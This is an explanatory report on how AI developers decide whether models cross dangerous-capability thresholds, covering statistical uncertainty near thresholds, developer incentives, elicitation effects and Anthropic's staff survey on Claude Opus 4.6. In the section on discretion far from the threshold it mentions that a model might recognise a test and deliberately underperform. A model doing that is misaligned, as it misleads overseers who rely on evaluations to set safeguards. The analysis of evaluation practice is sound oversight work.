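# Evaluator discretion and incentives in borderline AI capability determinations

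## What a capability determination is and who makes it

A capability determination is the formal decision that an AI model is above or below a stated level of some dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, breaking into well-defended computer systems or speeding up AI research. The companies that build the most advanced models usually make these decisions about their own products. A model above the stated level needs stronger protection against misuse and theft, and in some cases controls on its development.

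The levels come from a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The core of the policy is its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Developers wrote their own policies without a legal duty to do so, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), these policies have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

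### Three frameworks and their tiers

OpenAI has the simplest scheme, with two tiers. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a model as having High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. Under the second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. OpenAI continued to apply the existing tiers after that announcement, and *Path to Astra* designated a model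 Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity. In late September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that OpenAI was working on a framework for structured safety arguments during training.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. The company has set these levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and AI research. Version 3.1 also adds a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. If a model reaches either tier, Google DeepMind must judge the risk remaining after safeguards to be acceptable before it deploys the model externally. At the Critical tier, it also needs a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument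 about the risk. If a model reaches neither tier, the company deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment without a safety case or a review of safeguards.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began in 2023 with a ladder of AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards matched to a level of capability. It also promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It gave up the automatic pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, a change that TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) treats as the most important in the new text. The current document is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July. It has four thresholds:

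- a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons of a known kind;
- a model that lets a well-resourced team make new ones;
- AI systems with enough access and skill that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results;
- AI that fully automates, or dramatically accelerates, the work of large research teams.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Crossing a threshold therefore commits the company to less than it used to, but it still has consequences. For instance, if a model is over the research threshold and the public version of the risk report omits information that an outside safety researcher would need, Anthropic must have an external reviewer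 examine the full report.

### One determination from start to finish

Suppose that Anthropic has a new model and wants to know whether it is over the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The work starts with a threat model, an account of who could do harm with the system and how. Anthropic has in mind a team that has, for example, millions of dollars and members with recent PhDs from leading programmes, but lacks a particular kind of world-class specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred alive. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to carry out an entire weapons project, from design to deployment, that would otherwise have required recruiting one of those specialists. The weapon must also be capable of causing harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

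Nobody can run that as an experiment, so testers examine parts of it, such as whether the model can answer hard questions about laboratory method or whether people write better plans with its help than without it. Anthropic does not list the tests in its policy, and writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive. Google DeepMind describes this stage more fully. Its "early warning evaluations" measure how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level, and it sets an "alert threshold" meant to flag a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to closer analysis, with outside experts "as needed". The company may then apply safeguards. It may also adjust the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable.

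Scores depend on how hard testers try to get a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. This work is called elicitation. Google DeepMind notes that others may put far more effort into eliciting a dangerous capability than the company puts into assessing it, and takes this as a reason to test conservatively. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

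The results then go into a report. At Anthropic, in-house subject-matter experts assess the risk and draft the text, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well. These Risk Reports come out every three to six months. When the company releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, it produces a separate analysis. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, presents its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, in eight numbered claims, with conclusions such as "low", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". A list of limitations follows, and then a review of the assessment by Claude itself. Decision-makers therefore receive an argument with its conclusions graded in words, and the test scores are some of the evidence for it.

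Sign-off comes next, followed by the safeguards. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend the protections it already uses against known weapons to a wider range of uses. These protections include automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers, vetted access for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. Anthropic recommends that the industry go much further and make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get around the filters reliably or steal the model.

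### Who recommends and who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that follow from it. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", a power that may be decisive in a close case. After the two have approved the report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a financially disinterested oversight body, receive it along with the internal feedback. Approval from the board and the Trust is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks that other developers already create.

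OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments, oversees the company's risk framework and recommends which safeguards a model needs. Management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

Google DeepMind assigns the decision on remaining risk to "the appropriate governance function". The framework's governance section is a single paragraph and names no committee or officer. Frontier Risk's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version better overall than the old one, but it describes this section as thin and criticizes the company for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

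The arrangements differ in how much companies disclose and how many people have input, but in each one the company that built the model and intends to sell it makes the determination.

### From a score to a verdict

A threshold describes something that could happen in the world, such as a team managing without a specialist, while a test produces a score. Someone has to judge what the score implies about that event, and the frameworks give that person little guidance. For example, knowing that a model answers 70% of a set of virology questions correctly is not enough to determine whether a weapons programme could do without its virologist.

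Anthropic first tried to fix the link in advance by specifying evaluations and a safety margin, but abandoned this approach in October 2024. It reasoned that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Since then it has relied on argument from all the available evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, remarks that OpenAI's document contains almost nothing about the evaluations, so readers must look for them in the reports that accompany each model. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

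A loose link between score and threshold hardly matters for most models. When a model fails at the easy parts of a task, every sensible reading of the results leads to "below". The link causes trouble only in borderline calls, which are determinations where defensible choices of test, method or reading would change the verdict. For example, the verdict might change with one more round of elicitation or a different understanding of the word "significantly". A false "below" places a model under the threshold when it is over it, and a false "above" does the reverse.

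Borderline calls have become common enough for developers to discuss them openly. Anthropic gave the difficulty of such calls as one reason for the February 2026 rewrite, because the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, according to TuttoTech's summary of the company's account. In the same month, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below the threshold for AI research then in force, but said that confidence on this point required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Outsiders have sometimes read the evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed a threshold that the company had placed them below.

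Developers can also act before they reach a verdict. A rule-out is a claim that the evidence is strong enough to exclude the possibility that a model has reached the threshold. A developer that cannot make that claim can use precautionary treatment, applying the threshold's safeguards without finding that the model has reached it. OpenAI did this with its model Astra in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, tightened security and paused any work with the model that did not meet the new requirements, but stressed that it had not yet classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI made that classification about three weeks later.

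### The criticism in two parts

The usual objection to this conflates two claims. The first is that developers have the most discretion when a model is near a threshold. The second is that they use this discretion to favor a finding that the model is below the threshold, because they can then release it sooner and spend less on safeguards.

Much of the published criticism concerns discretion alone. The blogger Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a policy built on flexibility and "strong argument", which the company can rewrite at any time, comes down to trust in the company. That may well be right, but it doesn't address how the company uses that trust. A developer with wide discretion and no bias would produce erratic verdicts near the threshold, some too lenient and some too strict. Even a strongly biased developer would reach accurate verdicts if it had little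 discretion, because the results would leave it no choice.

The two claims therefore need separate evidence. To support the claim about discretion, critics need only show that another defensible test, or another fair reading of the threshold, would have reversed a real determination. The claim about direction is harder to establish. A single false "below" proves little, because an impartial assessor would sometimes make that mistake too. Critics would need to show that close calls are judged "below" more often than the evidence warrants, or that commercial considerations entered into a particular verdict. They would also have to account for the close calls that went the other way, such as Astra. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports another from 10 November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI research, and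 that it based this on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed in current models.

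## Why judgment decides when a result lies near the threshold

An example with invented numbers shows why developers have the most discretion near a threshold. A developer tests a model on 100 tasks, and the model solves 48. The developer's safety framework sets the capability threshold at a true success rate of 50%. The true rate is the share of tasks the model would solve if it attempted every task of that kind.

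A score of 48% on 100 tasks is below a 50% threshold, but the model's true rate may be 50% or higher, because a different set of 100 tasks would have produced a different score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a test's questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and notes that evaluators often don't make clear which they mean. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the true rate, is the square root of 0.48 × 0.52 / 100, or about 5 percentage points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same arithmetic to show that a model with 52 correct answers out of 100 is not reliably better than a model with 50.

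*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a simple method, suitable for small tests, for turning the score into a probability. The evaluator starts with a flat prior, which treats every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and updates it with the results. For 48 successes and 52 failures, this gives a Beta(49, 53) distribution, with a little over 34% of it above 50%. The model's true rate therefore has roughly a one in three chance of being above the threshold, even though its score is below it. With a score of 30, the chance is about 3 in 100,000.

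Using a flat prior is also a choice. Suppose an earlier, similar model solved 40 of 100 tasks, and the developer gives this result the same weight as the new one. The chance that the new model's true success rate is above the threshold then falls from 34% to under 5%. An evaluator who expects a big jump in ability between models would reject that reasoning, and no one can tell from the 48 successes which of them is right. If the new model had solved only 30 tasks, both would have concluded that it was below the threshold.

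### What five points can change

Suppose the developer has several defensible ways to run the test, and the choice among them can move the score by up to 5 points in either direction. The model that scored 48 could have scored 43 or 53, so if the verdict depends only on the score, the choice of method decides it. A model that scored 30 could have scored 25 or 35, and the verdict is "below" in both cases. The choice of method can change the verdict only for scores from 45 to 54.

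The choice of test setup can realistically shift a score by five points. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different limits on computing resources. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Part of the gap came from crashes, but generous limits also let the model use methods that needed more resources. Anthropic considers both tight and generous limits legitimate, so neither score is wrong.

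Scores also vary between runs of the same set-up. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks and found that a model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

A developer can exploit this variation by trying several set-ups and reporting only one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a formula for the expected gain from reporting the highest score. It multiplies the standard deviation of the scores by the average highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of set-ups. With five set-ups and a standard deviation of 3 points, the gain is about 3.5 points. Messing focuses on companies that want high scores, and cites the 27 private variants of Llama 4 that were tested on a public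 leaderboard before launch, of which only the best appeared. A developer that wanted to stay under a capability threshold would have reason to report the lowest score instead, and the same formula gives the expected reduction.

At least one real result has come close to its threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses Anthropic's uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help. In trials on biological protocols, the improvement was 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the twofold threshold Anthropic had set in advance for the trial. The samples were small and the figures came without confidence intervals, so Anterola and colleagues warn that the apparent rise toward 2 may be noise. A slightly different group of participants could plausibly have produced a result above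 the threshold.

### The cost of each mistake

So far the developer has had no stake in the answer. The expected-loss rule, a standard tool of decision theory, brings in the incentives. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, C_above the cost of a false "above", and C_below the cost of a false "below". A verdict of "above" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_above. The expected cost of "below" is p × C_below. "Above" is the cheaper verdict whenever

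p > C_above / (C_above + C_below)

Engineers use the same rule in manufacturing to decide whether to approve a production process whose quality they know only from samples. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) treats guard bands, which are safety margins around a threshold, as rough approximations of this rule. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) expresses the asymmetry between them as a single number.

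Suppose a developer loses 10 units from a false "above", through delayed sales and unnecessary safeguards, but only 2 from a false "below", because most of the harm falls on other people. The developer's cut-off, the probability of being above the threshold at which reporting "above" minimizes its expected loss, is 10/12, or 0.83. Society also loses 10 units from a false "above" but 100 from a false "below", so its cut-off is 10/110, or 0.09.

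When the model scores 48, p is 0.34. The developer prefers "below" because its expected loss is 0.68 for that verdict and 6.6 for "above". Society's expected loss is also 6.6 for "above" but 34 for "below", so "above" is much better for society. The two would agree on "below" if p were 0.01 and on "above" if it were 0.99.

| Tasks solved out of 100 | Chance that the true rate is above 50% | Developer's verdict | Society's verdict |
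|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.003% | below | below |
| 40 | 2% | below | below |
| 43 | 8% | below | below |
| 48 | 34% | below | above |
| 53 | 72% | below | above |
| 60 | 98% | above | above |

With these costs, the developer and society disagree about every score from 44 to 54. This can happen even when the developer is honest about p, if it applies the cut-off that suits its own costs. Safety frameworks do little to prevent that. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the industry's thresholds for cyberattacks and found that they generally work as strict yes-or-no points, with no explicit probabilities. If a framework does not state how likely a crossing must be before the safeguards apply, the developer has to choose that probability itself.

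The figures in the example could be badly wrong. A developer whose false "below" led to a disaster might face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of its customers. If it also weighted that mistake at 100, its cut-off would be the same as society's and the conflict would disappear. How developers actually weigh these consequences is an empirical question.

Intermediate values of p seem to be common in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold.

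### Three sources of doubt

The 34% in the example reflects only sampling error, which is the luck of which tasks were in the test and how the model answered them. A real determination is also uncertain because there is a gap between what the test measures and the ability the threshold describes, and because vague wording leaves it unclear where the threshold lies. Adding tasks to the test reduces only the sampling error.

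Sampling error at least has a well-understood remedy, which is to use more tasks. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. With 1,000 tasks instead of 100, the range of scores over which developer and society disagree would narrow from 11 points to fewer than 4. Wang adds that rerunning the same questions and averaging the results reduces the noise from the model's varying answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions.

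Bowyer and colleagues point out that specialised tests often have only tens or hundreds of questions, because expert labelling is expensive, and that the usual formula produces error bars that are too narrow for such small samples. Anterola and colleagues give the example of a model that completes a simulated cyberattack in 2 of 10 attempts. The confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

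The problem gets worse when results are not independent, for instance when some are repeated attempts at the same question. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites work showing that the correct standard error can then be more than three times the one evaluators usually report. In the invented example, tripling the standard error would raise the chance that a model scoring 30 is over the threshold from 3 in 100,000 to roughly 7%.

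The gap between test and ability is harder to close, because evaluators can often test only parts of a dangerous activity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes this to ethics and cost. In *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) judge that existing measurements are often weak because they may pick up test-taking artefacts instead of ability, fail to carry over to real use, or miss the abstract concept they are meant to capture. In their view, current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

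More tasks of the same kind cannot fix this, because they reduce sampling error but not the difference between set-ups. If the developer expanded its test to 10,000 tasks and the score were still 48%, the standard error would be half a percentage point, and the chance that the true rate is above 50% would seem to drop to about 3 in 100,000. But if another defensible set-up gave 53%, a developer that used it would be just as certain of the opposite verdict.

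Messing found this effect in real data from comparisons between chatbots. One AI judge with a single prompt scored the answers, and the usual 95% confidence interval should have contained the average over all the judges and prompts 95% of the time. It came reasonably close with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained that average only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around the result from that one judge and prompt.

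How much the evaluator's choices matter depends on the test. On a safety benchmark that used three AI judges, Messing attributed 44% of the variance in the average score to the choice of judge. On a multiple-choice test with an answer key, most of the variance came from the questions themselves, and adding questions was the best first step to reduce it. But the quality of the questions can matter more than their number. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that a subset of 300 questions from an established benchmark gave less noisy results than an automatically generated benchmark with more than 30,000.

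The set-up also accounts for only part of the gap. Even when an evaluator averages over many judges and prompts, the tasks can leave out the dangerous part of the activity. Messing acknowledges that the proposed method cannot detect this omission, and gives the example of a toxicity test that would be precise but incomplete because it contains no coded hate speech.

Vague wording creates doubt about the threshold rather than the model. Jackson and colleagues list words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant" that frameworks use without clear definitions. Suppose the framework in the example had asked whether the model solves "a significant share" of the tasks. A model with a score of 48 has a 73% chance of being over the threshold if a reader takes this to mean 45%, but only an 8% chance if the reader takes it to mean 55%. Testing the model on ten thousand more tasks would establish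 its true rate almost exactly, but the two readers would still disagree about the threshold.

### Discretion far from the threshold

When a model scores 30 against a threshold of 50, judgment hardly matters, but only if the test works, the developer has drawn out the model's full ability, and the threshold doesn't change.

Tests can have serious flaws. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a popular test of programming ability, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores, and others accepted incomplete ones, which raises them. Suppose, though, that 30 of the 100 tasks in the invented test were impossible to pass. A model able to solve half of the sound tasks would then score 35, which looks safely below the threshold even though its true rate is exactly at the threshold.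 OpenAI states that it uses evaluations of this kind in decisions under its Preparedness Framework.

Poor elicitation can also hide a large difference. Messing cites an experiment in which changing only the prompt's format moved a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. In the simulated cyberattacks that Anterola and colleagues discuss, success rises with the number of tokens (units of text) a model may process and shows no sign of a plateau. A model that fails all ten attempts under one token limit may therefore succeed under a higher one. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which would make the results misleading at any distance from the threshold.

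Whether a result counts as near the threshold depends on where the threshold is and what is at stake. If the threshold were 1% instead of 50%, a model that failed all 100 tasks would still have a 36% chance of being over it, assuming a flat prior. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a related result for rare harmful behaviour: when the true rate of harm is low enough relative to the number of trials an evaluator can run, a test that finds no harm cannot be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. For such harms, the paper recommends other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks. Higher stakes have a similar effect. If a false "below" did society 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, society's cut-off would fall to 0.001, and even a score of 35 would call for a verdict of "above".

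A score well below the threshold may not stay there long. OpenAI reports that the leading models' success rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At that pace, a model family that scored 30 would reach 50 in about three months.

These cases qualify the claim about discretion but don't refute it. When a result is near the threshold, a critic may be unable to find any mistake in the developer's choice of method. A verdict on a result far from the threshold usually changes only if the evaluation has a serious flaw, such as a broken test or a prompt that severely impairs the model's performance. Outsiders can demonstrate such a flaw if the developer publishes enough detail.

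Changing the threshold is the exception because it requires no flaw in the evidence. Anterola and colleagues recount that in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that many models already gave "significant help" towards novel chemical and biological weapons if one took its threshold at face value. Anthropic considered this reading too literal to match the risks the policy addressed, placed Claude Opus 4.7 below the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. The verdict depended far more on this interpretation, which may have been sensible, than on any score.

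A developer can also have no threshold for a capability. Anthropic's policy once listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but never settled on a threshold, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the later of two evaluations that Anterola and colleagues cite. This stronger result triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

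## How the choice of evidence shapes the verdict, and the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Once the tests are finished, evaluators still have to decide which results count, whether the model had enough help, which people to compare it with, and what to do when results conflict or the tests have become too easy. Anthropic faced all of these decisions in February 2026, when it placed Claude Opus 4.6 below AI R&D-4, its threshold for AI research. A model crossed that threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with the model describes the tests and their results, and it records most of these decisions.

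### Which tests count, and which people

Anthropic's automated tests of research ability compare the model's work with a fixed threshold, often a human expert's result. The model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing hard software bugs | 22.5 of 45 | 21.24 |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100× | 190× with the standard scaffold, 427× with an experimental one |
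| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 in two variants |
| Forecasting, hard variant (a lower error is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler, complex test cases | 90% | 65.83% |
| Second suite of research tasks | 0.6 | 0.6124 |

An evaluator could support very different conclusions by picking one row of the table. The software bug results apply to a checkpoint below AI R&D-4, which Opus 4.6 missed by about one bug. On the second suite of research tasks, which resemble the work of Anthropic's own researchers, it scored just above the threshold, as its predecessor Opus 4.5 had with 0.604.

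Passing that mark did not oblige Anthropic to answer "above", because it had designed the second suite so that a low score would rule the threshold out and a high score would only call for closer scrutiny. Once the model passes such a test, the developer has lost one reason for answering "below" and needs to find another. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out AI R&D-4, and planned to discontinue them.

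The comparison with people also leaves room for judgment. For the task of speeding up low-level code, Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold one. By that estimate, Opus 4.6 did a little less than a day's work with the standard scaffold and more than a week's work with the experimental one.

Anthropic changed the threshold for one of its biology trials between models. In the trial, people with PhDs wrote a laboratory protocol with the model's help, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic would have counted an average below 4.5 failures as an important sign of rising capability. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, because it thought this better matched the obstacles people meet when they take a protocol into the laboratory.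 The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both thresholds, so the change didn't affect the result. It would matter for a later model that averaged 3 failures, which would count as a sign of rising capability only under the old threshold.

The same trial shows how hard it can be to compare one model with the next. The group using Opus 4.5 had four days for the task and averaged 5.6 failures, a better result than the Opus 4.6 group's, which had only three days. Anthropic acknowledged that the time difference may explain some of the gap.

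### How far elicitation moves a score

The card also shows how much a score depends on settings. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 solved 55.1% of the tasks at its lowest effort setting and 65.4% at its highest. Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on the same tasks and got 57.5% with one scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Both gaps are larger than the five points that determined the verdict in the invented 100-task example.

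The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied the effect of computing budget in more depth. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and expert knowledge. The researchers allowed each attempt between 5 million and 100 million tokens and let the models submit answers repeatedly. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they ran every task both with and without telling the model whether its answer was right. On several benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and the mathematics test FrontierMath, scores kept rising well past the budgets evaluators normally use.

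AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which draws on this work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The effect was larger in cybersecurity, where AISI measures a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. If a developer had set its threshold at one working day of expert hacking, the same model would exceed it only at the larger budget.

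The right budget depends on the purpose. McFadyen and colleagues point out that high-budget results are informative about well-resourced attackers, and low-budget results about people with less money. Telling a model whether its answer is right can be realistic in a hacking test, because a hacker can often see whether an attack has worked, but someone following a laboratory protocol may learn that it was wrong only after weeks of work, if at all. The evaluator therefore has to choose test conditions that fit the threat, and people who picture the threat differently will choose different conditions.

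A fixed token budget also makes progress look slower than it is. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, and that the trend in cyber time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that tests each new model under last year's limit, perhaps for consistency, will tend to underestimate how much closer the model is to the threshold.

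More effort doesn't always help, however. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower at maximum effort than at high effort. Elaborate scaffolds don't always help either. METR (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex, the specialised coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, gave Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon than METR's default scaffolds did. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

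A new scaffold made almost no difference in METR's comparison but more than doubled the result on Anthropic's code-speedup task, so evaluators can't correct for weak elicitation by adding a standard allowance to the score. Anthropic took its result as a sign that current tools, rather than the model's limits, might be holding performance back.

### Saturated tests and conflicting results

A test is saturated when a model does so well that the score no longer shows how much more it could do. AISI's cybersecurity tasks have begun to saturate. The longest takes a skilled person 12 hours, and AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest tasks nearly every time, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The results establish a minimum for the two models' ability but leave its upper limit very uncertain.

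A developer in this position can build harder tests if it has time before the release. It can presume that a model that passes every test for a capability has it, or apply the safeguards without deciding whether it does. It can also keep the verdict "below the threshold" and support it with another kind of evidence. Anthropic did this for AI R&D-4, relying on its staff's impressions of the model. As a precaution, it also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which would have been required if the model had crossed the threshold.

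Anthropic had conflicting results on novel biological weapons. Opus 4.6 was its first model to pass the lower mark on each of six short computational biology tasks, and it beat human experts on another biology benchmark. In the protocol trial, however, people using the model still made critical errors. Experts who probed it found it useful for speed and breadth but not consistently capable of new ideas. Anthropic gave more weight to the trial and the experts' assessments than to the benchmarks, and judged the model to be below the threshold, with what it called a substantial degree of uncertainty.

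That weighting is defensible, because a trial in which people use the model is closer to the danger than a set of computer exercises. But it relies on small groups. Another of the biology trials split 20 PhD biologists into a group with the model and a group with only the internet. For AI research, Anthropic had no comparable trial of the model doing an entry-level researcher's job over weeks or months, and used a survey instead.

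### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6, given better scaffolding and tools, was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Anthropic said they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The final tally was 0 of 16, and Anthropic wrote in the system card that its determination rested primarily on this survey. In the February edition of its Risk Report, Anthropic gave only the final tally: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It judged the risk of catastrophe from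 automated research to be very low.

Besides surveying staff, Anthropic had looked at how its engineers used the model, and found many real tasks that it failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Survey respondents described similar weaknesses, saying the model could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself, lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise its plans. Some also reported that, with guidance, it sometimes finished a week's entry-level work in less than a day.

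The choice of respondents probably affected the answers. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, but this one included people from general research and maintenance. Anthropic made this change because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, which could exaggerate how much of the company's research the model could take over. But it acknowledged that people who have used a model less know less about what it can do. The median estimate was that the model doubled respondents' productivity, a smaller gain than in the earlier surveys.

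Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many "yes" answers would count against a verdict of "below". It expected only that a model over the threshold would receive "many" of them, across most or all areas of work. The verdict might therefore have stayed the same even if the five respondents, out of 16, who first answered "yes" had all kept to their answers.

### METR's objections

METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May 2026, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. One version assesses the report as Anthropic issued it, and the other allows for corrections METR expected the company to make. In both, METR judged that the evidence Anthropic presented was not enough to support the company's conclusion.

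One of its main objections is that the lowest answer a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had believed there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, each would have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic would have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. It would have reported the same if all 16 had put the chance at 1%. If the staff's estimates were accurate, a developer that placed ten models below the threshold on such results would be wrong about four of them at 40%, and probably about none at 1%.

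Under the expected-loss rule, the 50% line is the right cut-off only if a false "above" and a false "below" are equally bad. With the invented losses used earlier, society's cut-off was 9%, and a respondent who answers "under 50%" could be on either side of that. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

Anthropic followed up with the five people whose answers pointed to "above" but not with the other 11, so the follow-ups could lower the number of dissenters but not raise it. If one of the 11 had misread the question as asking about a harder threshold, the follow-ups would not have caught the mistake. METR added that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form.

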